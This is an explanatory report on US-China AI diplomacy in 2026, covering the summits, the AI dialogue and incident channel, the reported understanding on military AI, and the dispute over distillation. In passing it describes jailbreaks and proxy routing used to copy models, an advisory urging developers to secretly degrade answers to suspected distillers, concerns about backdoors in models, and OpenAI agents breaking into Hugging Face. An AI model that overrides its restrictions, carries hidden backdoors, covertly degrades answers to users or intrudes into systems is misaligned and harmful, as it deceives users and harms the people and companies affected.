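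Chinese officials took some time to reach this view. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing at first suspected American hype or a pretext for keeping China out. It then began to worry that American firms could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics open to attack. By late August, officials feared that the United States could use Mythos against China and questioned why Anthropic denied them access for normal purposes, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

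Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing American national security. It also refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to New York Times reporting cited by Semafor. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, thought Washington should at least consider letting China use such models for defence. However, a model that can find holes in a bank's code so that they can be fixed can also be used to break into other banks.

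Chinese officials said little in public about Mythos. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry on 7 May who would lead the Chinese side in possible AI talks, the ministry said it had no information. Laurie Chen of Reuters wrote on 13 May that the Communist Party's flagship journal had complained that Western measures on AI had become a "systematic ecosystem blockade" of China. But just before the summit, the *People's Daily* named AI safety and climate change as challenges the two countries shared. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety and advised both sides to "check brakes before setting off".

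Chinese scholars went further. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises an essay of 13 May from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank in Beijing. The essay used Mythos as an example of how fast general-purpose AI was improving, and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Two years earlier, in Geneva, Chinese officials had treated loss of control as a theoretical concern. The think tank does not speak for the government, but its essay shows that the concern had become respectable. In June Li Yan, a senior figure at the same institute, warned in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) that the breakthrough might intensify geopolitical competition.

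Both messages can be sincere, because a government can fear criminals with powerful models and also resent being denied access to those models. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Chen that Washington sees AI as a dangerous technology it must contain, while Beijing sees that containment as an attack on a technology every economy needs.

### The Beijing summit, 13–15 May 2026

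China came to the summit with a more definite proposal than the United States. It had suggested formal AI talks led by Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, according to a source who spoke to Chen. American officials spoke of a "channel of communication" whose form was "yet to be determined". They put AI near the top of the agenda but told Chen that substantive commitments were unlikely. Kratsios and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, travelled with Trump.

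On 14 May, while Trump was still in China, Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking. They would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", according to a transcript published by Geopolitechs. A week earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported a broader agenda that might also include autonomous weapons and models that behave unexpectedly. Bessent later ranked the planned AI talks with trade and investment as one of the summit's three most important achievements, and expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks.

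In the CNBC interview he also called the United States the "undisputed leader" and said it would discuss guardrails with the Chinese because they were "substantially behind us" but had "a very advanced A.I. industry". This has some logic, since a country that is ahead can discuss limits without seeming to beg for them, and it has reason to do so only if its rival is close enough to be dangerous.

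Bessent's remark was bound to confirm an old suspicion among some Chinese listeners that the United States seeks rules to hold others back when its technological lead is small, and uses pressure when its lead is large. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote on the day of the interview that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington had defined alone. Bessent was speaking to an American audience and may have needed to present the talks as a result of American strength to make them acceptable at home.

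Trump was less committed. He told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails and that "we want to have some", but also that it was hard to put them on "when we are competing with each other". He spent more of his answer on America's lead, which he said had very much surprised Xi.

Chips caused less disagreement than they had in Geneva, at least in public. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said export controls were not a major topic, and Trump at first said the issue "didn't come up", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a research centre at Fudan. One reason may be that Washington had by then approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese firms, and Beijing was holding up the purchases because it feared depending on American technology. China still objected to American limits on chipmaking equipment, but for the moment it could not press its Geneva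 complaint as forcefully.

China confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, when Guo answered a reporter's question about it. He did not say what it would cover, when it would begin or who would take part.

### Why the White House fact sheet left AI out

Two days before Guo spoke, the White House published its own list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The list includes new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, and Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion a year in farm goods. It does not mention AI, although Bessent had promised a protocol on television three days earlier.

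The White House may not have mentioned AI talks because there was nothing firm enough to announce. The two sides had published no agenda or date, and an American official had admitted beforehand that the form of the channel was undecided. But the White House did include other items that were at least as vague, such as a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea and a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

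The document's purpose explains more of AI's absence. Its title refers to results for American workers, farmers and industry, and most of its entries are things China will buy or allow. The fact sheet after Busan also left out AI, although Xi had raised it there. The May document doesn't mention Taiwan either, so the White House evidently did not list every subject that mattered. But a habit of leaving subjects out cannot explain why Washington was still silent in July.

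Domestic politics may explain both the omission and the long delay. Shortly before the summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. Many of them saw AI as a race that only one country could win. The Senate was divided, but not along party lines. The Republican James Lankford supported talks and the Democrat Andy Kim was open to them, while Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, told Semafor that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

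The administration had promised to win the AI race, so it would have found it awkward to announce joint guardrails with China. By leaving the subject to Bessent's interviews, it could begin talks without making them a presidential promise. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, but it fits what Trump said on Fox about guardrails and competition. The omission mattered to Beijing because Chinese analysts already doubted that American commitments would last if the mood in Washington changed, and the White House could more easily drop a dialogue it had never formally announced.

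### Preparations from June to September

Bessent's four to eight weeks passed without a meeting. In June Trump signed the executive order on testing frontier models, which, as Brookings pointed out, gave American negotiators a policy of their own to discuss. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes this instead as pressure to shut off the models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China.

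Brookings called the episode a "debacle" and a setback to stable American governance of AI. It can't have reassured Beijing either, because Washington had treated a leading model as a strategic asset and shown that it could cut foreigners off from it within days.

In July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, with Bessent in the lead. Triolo expected little from a first meeting and thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made AI-driven attacks a less hypothetical concern. Chinese officials were still asking what the agenda was, partly to decide whom to send, according to Bloomberg. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also wrote in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that few details were available as the summit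 approached.

On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published terms for the talks. The account often signals official thinking. It argued that before any "substantive" discussion, the United States had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The two countries also had to decide together which problems were real security threats and which were "mere technological competition". Most of the post, titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", was an attack on Anthropic.

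A week later Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that Washington hoped to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. One source said the Americans had floated the idea that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks.

This idea has some practical appeal. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see when a customer uses it to probe thousands of networks, and it could warn a company in the other country without either government handing over secrets. But the developer of an open-weight model can't see what an attacker does with a copy on private machines. The proposal also conflicted with the terms that Yuyuantantian had published. Yuyuantantian had complained that Washington left American companies too free, and Washington was now suggesting that companies supervise themselves.

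Bessent and He discussed AI in New York on 20 September even though American testing of frontier models was still voluntary, so the condition in Beijing's post was probably a bargaining position. The White House was reluctant to publicize the talks until almost the last moment. When Reuters asked about its report of a mid-September dialogue, an official replied that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting".

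## What did the two governments agree between September and November 2026?

Between September and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Each government described the dialogue and the channel in only three sentences in its list of results from Xi's September visit. According to Bessent, the two presidents also agreed on a principle about military AI, but he is the only public source for this.

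### New York, 20 September

Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, on a Sunday, four days before Xi was due at the White House. JPMorgan lent them its Manhattan headquarters because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The bank took no part in the talks, which lower-ranking officials continued on Monday.

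Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He told reporters that it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". He presented the proposal as a line of communication rather than anything like a treaty. That was prudent in domestic politics, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and few American policymakers supported even formal talks.

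Before the meeting, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported a longer American list. It included AI-directed cyberattacks, the misuse of AI agents, and a request that laboratories in both countries share information about threats. In what they published about AI later that week, the two governments included a weaker form of the alert proposal but none of these items.

Greer said the talks had left out export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. American officials had said much the same before the Geneva talks, but the Chinese delegation raised the controls there anyway. Stanciuc reports no Chinese complaint about the controls at the New York meeting. Li and He could still have brought up chips in private, because they were negotiating over trade with the same two Americans.

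Bessent called the meeting "very successful", as CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported. Li called it "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. Xinhua listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal. By the Monday, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. The two sides had agreed to meet again about AI but not set a date, place or format.

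China's commerce ministry gave the meeting a more formal status four days later. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This wording let Beijing count Sunday's conversation as an official dialogue without denying the 2024 meeting in Geneva. The spokesperson described the trade topics in detail, including tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils, but gave AI one sentence and did not say what the officials had discussed about it.

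### Washington, 23–25 September

Trump and Xi held their main talks at the White House on the morning of 24 September. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said that both countries had strong AI capabilities, could cooperate more than they competed, and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He suggested that they continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, which he said had to stay under human control.

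The remark about guarding against each other was probably a polite complaint about chip controls and American companies that refuse Chinese customers. Xi had attacked export controls by name at Woodside. The ministry's account of what he said in Washington about AI does not mention the controls, so he was either less angry about them or less willing to disrupt a state visit.

The White House published its list of results late on Friday, and Beijing published its own on Saturday. The AI dialogue and the incident channel are together item seven of eight on Beijing's list. CBS News reported that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

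The most important change for the AI talks since May was that both governments had now announced them. The White House included the dialogue in its list this time, which made it a presidential commitment that Trump would find at least slightly awkward to drop.

Beijing had moved from silence to agreement within a week, perhaps because the published commitment required less than Bessent's proposal. In New York he had suggested that the governments notify each other of incidents that threatened national security, but in Washington they agreed only to establish a channel. A government could meet this commitment by keeping the channel open, without ever sending a warning on it.

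### The two official texts

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from each government's list. The passages are so similar that officials almost certainly drafted them together.

| Point | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
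| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

After Geneva, each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The September passages contain no complaints. They share the phrase "risks and benefits", which also appears in the Chinese account of Xi's remarks on 24 September. Officials either settled the wording before the presidents met or took it from Xi.

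The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The White House used the new term in its list before the change was official. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed the executive order that replaces the old term on 29 September, three days after both lists came out.

The difference in wording is mostly political. Trump could announce that Xi had accepted his term, "superintelligence", while Xi could keep using "AI". The difference could cause confusion later, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability. If officials ever write detailed rules for "SI incidents" in English and "AI incidents" in Chinese, someone may argue that only the Chinese text covers a failure of an ordinary model. A shared definition would solve this, but the governments have not published one.

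The difference between "by" and "in" is smaller still. Washington's wording allowed a meeting in October, while Beijing's specified November. This made no practical difference, because Bessent and others were still describing the exchange as a future event well into November. The difference between "established" and "agree on the establishment" may also be no more than drafting style, but the Americans do tend to announce things early. Greer said in September that the new Board of Trade, a body for negotiating tariff cuts, had "been made operational", but it did not hold its first meeting until 13 November.

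Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it the "next round", so they must have counted an earlier one. This was presumably the New York meeting that the commerce ministry had called a first dialogue.

If so, the AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, but it is unclear whether it is still part of them. The commerce ministry said that follow-up work would continue under the trade mechanism. But the foreign ministry's list has trade consultations as item five and the AI dialogue as item seven, as if they were separate. If the two are one process, a government that walks out of the trade talks over tariffs would also walk out of the AI dialogue. Naming a chair or a lead agency for the dialogue would help to settle the question, but neither government has done so.

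### What the texts leave out

The dialogue requires each government only to send someone to a meeting and exchange views. Neither government agreed to test a model, delay a release, restrict who can use a system, or tell the other about any particular event. They made no provision for checking compliance, though they promised little that would need checking. They also did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew what sort of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

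Both texts also omit the subject that opened the 2026 talks, which was keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent had promised a protocol for this on CNBC in May, but the September passages do not mention criminals, terrorists or a protocol. Officials may have left the details for later, since "risks" could cover all of these, but the wording is still a retreat from Bessent's promise.

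The word "benefits" was useful to both sides. In Geneva, China had asked for joint research and access to technology, and it can now raise both under an agreed heading. On 28 September it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026), which sounds more like industrial policy than disaster prevention. Trump could describe the dialogue to American supporters as something other than a negotiation over limits.

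At the time of the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. In May he had told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails.

The American president's remark did not contradict the agreement, because the dialogue and the channel let officials talk about dangerous models without putting guardrails on the companies that build them. But Beijing now knew that he did not want shared limits on frontier models, and that the dialogue was therefore unlikely to produce them.

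### The planned military memorandum

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned the planned memorandum on crisis communication in a sentence below its eight numbered results. The sentence doesn't mention AI or give a date. It covers military crises in general, such as a collision between warships or aircraft, and appears beside an agreement to keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemen in China.

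The memorandum could still become important for AI. If an autonomous American drone strayed towards a Chinese ship, naval officers would have to respond within minutes and would be more likely to use a military line than one finance officials had negotiated. The September list does not cover how the memorandum and the incident channel would work together, or which would take precedence if a faulty model were controlling a weapon.

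### Bessent's speech, 10 November

In a New York speech nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. He also repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

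Testing before release was a new topic that neither September text mentions, and it would make the talks more technical. An exchange of testing methods could be quite practical. American evaluators could, for example, explain how they measure whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in banking software. But it would be hard to decide who should attend, since China has no counterpart to CAISI. Talks between a Treasury official and a vice-premier could produce an agreement in favor of testing without any exchange of methods.

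In prepared remarks to an American audience, Bessent said the two sides "had agreed" on the channel, but he introduced testing with "we also expect". The difference was probably deliberate. Xi's published remarks on AI in Washington and Shenzhen do not mention testing before release. Bessent's speech is therefore good evidence of the American agenda for November, but weak evidence that China had accepted it.

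EconoTimes reported Bessent as saying that the channel should let a government quickly warn the other when a model from its own country is involved in a serious incident. These are the incidents that a government is best placed to know about and has the most reason to hide.

Bessent also used much of the speech to keep expectations low. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide. He may have been protecting himself from critics at home.

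### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the two men hugged. Ng reports that Trump spoke about Iran's nuclear programme, the Strait of Hormuz, trade and American farmers in the opening remarks. Ng reports no mention of AI in those remarks.

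Beijing published its version the same evening. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) contains one sentence from Xi on AI. He called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against its "safety risks" and ensure that it always remains under human control. Another English version of Xinhua's report has "security risks" instead. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, which probably explains the difference and could easily lead two delegations to understand the same discussion differently.

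Xi's appeal in November was close to what he had said in Washington in September, when he spoke of preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, meaning harm done by people using it. This time he spoke of safety risks more broadly and asked for "coordination" as well as communication. One sentence in a news agency's summary is too little to tell whether these changes reflect new thinking in Beijing or only a different speechwriter.

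While in Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global rules for AI. This did not contradict the September agreement, which was between two countries and created no rules. But Xi wants a world regulator as well as a telephone line between the two governments, so Trump's position limited cooperation to the part of China's programme that required least of the United States.

The White House does not appear to have published a readout of the meeting so, unlike in September, there is no official American text to compare with Xinhua's. Xinhua's account mentions a plan to draw up an "action plan" for the wider relationship, but not the incident channel, the AI dialogue or military decisions.

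### Did the presidents agree on military AI?

The claim that they did comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November, after he returned from China. According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. He described it in at least three ways:

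- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different commitments. The first version applies to any military decision. Many warships already carry guns that can detect and shoot at an incoming missile without a person approving each shot, because a person would be too slow. Read literally, the first version would rule out such a weapon if it used AI. The other two would probably allow it, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation. Bessent did not say what counts as "major", and it is unclear whether a raid by a few drones or a cyberattack on a power grid would qualify.

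"Involved" is also a weak word. It covers both an officer who spends an hour questioning a plan of attack and one who presses a button because the software recommends it. The Lima statement of 2024 used the stronger phrase "human control", but only for the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the presidents extended the idea to all major military operations, but in weaker terms.

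There are reasons to believe that the two leaders reached an understanding of this kind. Bessent had just come back from the summit, he was specific about the subject, and Xi has said for years that AI must stay under human control. Neither leader had to give up much to agree. There is also no sign that the United States offered better chips in exchange. Bessent said in the same interview that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy. The Commerce Department had also tightened access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

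However, the evidence is much weaker than it was for Lima, where both governments published the same words within hours. The only source is a finance minister who was promoting the results of his president's trip. China does not appear to have confirmed the military point. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with it, but could also apply to civilian systems such as chatbots or self-driving cars.

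Beijing may have been content without a published commitment, given how long it had hesitated over the Lima statement. A published commitment about all major operations would invite questions about the People's Liberation Army's own weapons. The public evidence also does not rule out that Xi only nodded at a general remark by Trump and that Bessent described this as an agreement.

The understanding on military AI has no public text that China can be held to, although the leaders were able to put other military matters in writing. That same day, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries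 to comply, but its text is public, so anyone can complain if one of the three breaks it.

Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work. The Reuters account refers to "other safeguards" besides human involvement but does not name them. It would be a mistake to present "minimum guardrails" as the two governments' own term for the results of these meetings, because the phrase does not appear in the AI passages of their September lists, in Xinhua's Shenzhen account or in Bessent's reported remarks.

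Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he urged American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. These positions are compatible, and Washington holds both. But Chinese officials who watched the interview heard one cabinet member, within a few minutes, both announce an agreement with their president and call their country's models a threat.

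### Did the November exchange take place?

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public record that the AI talks took place. Neither government appears to have announced a date, a list of participants or a result. On 10 November Bessent was still saying he expected them, and on 17 November EconoTimes described them as due. The reports on Shenzhen from 19 and 20 November do not mention a separate session on AI.

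The officials may have met without announcing it, but China's commerce ministry would probably have reported a formal round of the AI dialogue, which both presidents had endorsed. The ministry publicised the New York conversation within four days, and on 19 November it announced that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting, a video call about tariffs, six days earlier.

Alternatively, the two governments may regard the Shenzhen summit itself as the November round. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, and Xi did raise AI there. In that case, the round was part of an hour-long conversation that also covered trade, drugs, online fraud and Taiwan, and it could hardly have included the detailed discussion of testing that Bessent had promised nine days earlier.

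The most likely explanation is that the meeting was delayed. The talks Bessent had expected within eight weeks of the May summit also started late, after four months. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm in itself, but it would be more worrying if neither government felt the need to explain it, because the November date was the only deadline in the September agreement on AI.

### Before the Miami summit

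Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Published expectations for the meeting are mostly about trade. The presidents have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts also see threats to the relationship in the new American chip restrictions and the changing politics in Washington, where Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections.

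Neither government appears to have published plans for discussing AI in Miami. The presidents could use the meeting to set a new date for the dialogue or put the military understanding in writing, and either would take only a sentence. If they fail to extend the truce, Bessent and He will have to deal with a tariff dispute in January, which will leave them less time for the AI talks.

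## What do the two governments accuse each other of in public, and how is it received?

On 24 April 2026 a US Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing. The same day, the State Department reportedly sent China a formal message about Chinese companies copying American AI models. It also told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article in the American law and security journal Just Security. For the rest of the year the two governments held talks about AI and traded accusations over it, sometimes in the same week.

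### The April memorandum on distillation

The State Department's message came a day after Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, signed memorandum NSTM-4. In it he told federal agencies that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy much of its ability at lower cost. Kratsios promised to share information with American developers and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, but he announced no penalty.

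To distill a model, an engineer sends it a very large number of prompts and trains a second model to produce similar answers. If the prompts are programming problems and the first model shows its reasoning, the second model can be trained on millions of worked solutions that human programmers would charge far more to write. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that developers can use such answers at every stage of training. The engineer does not need the first model's code or parameters, so securing them does not prevent the copying.

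Companies often do this legitimately, for example to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Kratsios accepted that but objected to copying without permission. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese-controlled companies, so a Chinese laboratory that wants answers from its Claude models has to get them through someone else's account. According to Defense One (2026), Kratsios wrote on X that the culprits used "tens of thousands of proxies" and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

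Kratsios named no company in the memorandum, and the public evidence came from American developers. In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to another article in Just Security, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically, and had used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

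The developers are best placed to know who uses their systems, but they have an interest in the outcome. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for American controls on chip sales to China. A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much a Chinese model gained from them. Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any laboratory.

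The phrase "principally based in China" covers private companies and leaves open whether the Chinese government knew or approved. The distinction between the companies and the country soon blurred, as in the title of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Chinese officials also replied as if Kratsios had accused the whole country. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, called the claims groundless and urged Washington to "respect facts, discard prejudice, stop suppressing China's technological development" (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). China's embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" and said China took intellectual property seriously. Neither reply addressed Anthropic's figures.

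Scholars at Fudan University answered in more detail a month later and accused Washington of double standards. They noted that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had trained well-known models on data from OpenAI's systems. Anthropic itself had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, had built a new model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it admitted only after developers noticed Kimi's name in the software.

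The Cursor example is weaker than it looks, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on, while Anthropic had barred Chinese companies from using Claude. The settlement with authors is more awkward for the American side, because it suggests that a leading accuser had also taken material without its owners' permission.

The Fudan scholars also argued that distillation can bring a model close to the original's performance on particular tasks but cannot transfer the underlying design, where DeepSeek and others have made their own advances. Kratsios had made a similar point for a different purpose, writing that distilled models could appear to match the originals on selected tests but doubting that their abilities would hold up over time. If both are right, distillation explains less of China's progress than some American officials imply.

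### How Americans received the memorandum

On 22 April, the day before Kratsios signed, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill on what it calls model extraction. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the culprits, require a public list of them, and allow the president to impose sanctions. Its sponsor, the Republican Bill Huizenga, called the practice "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion". The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Just Security approved of leaving sanctions to the president's discretion, because he could then withhold them while bargaining with Beijing.

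American developers mostly wanted help detecting copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about suspected cases through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but they were unsure how much antitrust law allowed competitors to tell each other. Industry groups warned that the House bill would burden cloud providers by requiring them to check their customers more closely. Sanctions could also affect American firms that had built products on Chinese models.

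Independent experts disagreed mainly about remedies. Kyle Chan of Brookings told O'Brien that separating unauthorised copying from ordinary use would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", though he thought the government could help companies coordinate. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, called for specific penalties and for rules that connect distillation with access to chips. The two are connected because a laboratory needs chips to train on the answers it collects, but the connection also gave supporters of export controls another reason to tighten them just before the May summit.

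### Six companies named in September

The charge became more specific on 8 September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The three American security agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This went further than Kratsios had in April, although awareness is a weaker charge than approval or direction.

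According to the agencies, the companies doing the copying bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide a customer's location. If an American company blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

The agencies also asserted that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Just Security had said the public record was not enough to settle this point. The agencies' published argument for it is thin, because they infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

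Some of the agencies' dates are hard to reconcile. They wrote that DeepSeek had used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the main charge, but they gave Beijing a chance to reply on the facts.

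Chinese officials rejected the US distillation advisory. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that Mao had not addressed the allegations against individual companies, the account of how they routed their requests, or the shared subscriptions. The companies had offered no public rebuttal either.

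China's commerce ministry gave a fuller answer on 9 September, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Its spokesperson called distillation a "neutral technical means" that developers everywhere use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also accused Washington of "technological hegemony" and of wanting a monopoly over computing power. The ministry defended learning from other companies' models as normal, which is in tension with Mao's claim that Chinese models are the product of self-reliance.

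The commerce ministry ended by threatening "resolute countermeasures" if the United States suppressed Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation". It added that China was still willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" in the dialogue that the two presidents had agreed on in May.

Only American agencies signed the September warning, although they called for a response that included allied nations. Allied agencies often co-sign American warnings about Chinese hacking, as agencies from a dozen countries did in August 2025. Allies may have doubted the distillation charge or seen it as an American commercial dispute, since all the companies that complained were American.

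The document also advises American developers to "subtly alter responses" to people they suspect of distillation, so that the copied answers are worth less. If Chan is right that distillers are hard to tell apart from ordinary customers, some innocent customers will also get worse answers without knowing it. Chinese users who already distrust American technology can now point to an official recommendation to degrade it in secret.

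### Warnings about Chinese open-weight models

American officials also worry about what people can do with Chinese models after their release. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Kratsios wrote in April that distillation allowed foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. If the developer then publishes the trained parameters, anyone can get much of the original model's ability without its safeguards. This part of the American complaint has the most to do with safety, and it should concern Beijing too, because Chinese criminals can download the same files.

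The subject became urgent for Washington in mid-July, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Axios reported on 20 July that Trump administration officials were again discussing ways to restrict Chinese models in the United States. Yu (2026), in *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* ("Kimi's rise heats up regulation as the US considers blocking Chinese models"), summarised Axios' account of earlier proposals:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, so that American companies would generally need a licence to use their technology.
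- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office discussed publishing warnings about the risks of Chinese models.
- The White House considered letting American companies host such models only if they guaranteed their safety and accepted liability for incidents.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft restrictions on open Chinese models under its powers over supply chains.

None of these proposals took effect, partly because some officials feared they would hold back innovation. Several of those officials had since left, and supporters of restrictions had gained influence. According to Yu, these supporters worried about how Chinese models handle data and whether the models might contain back doors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to take control.

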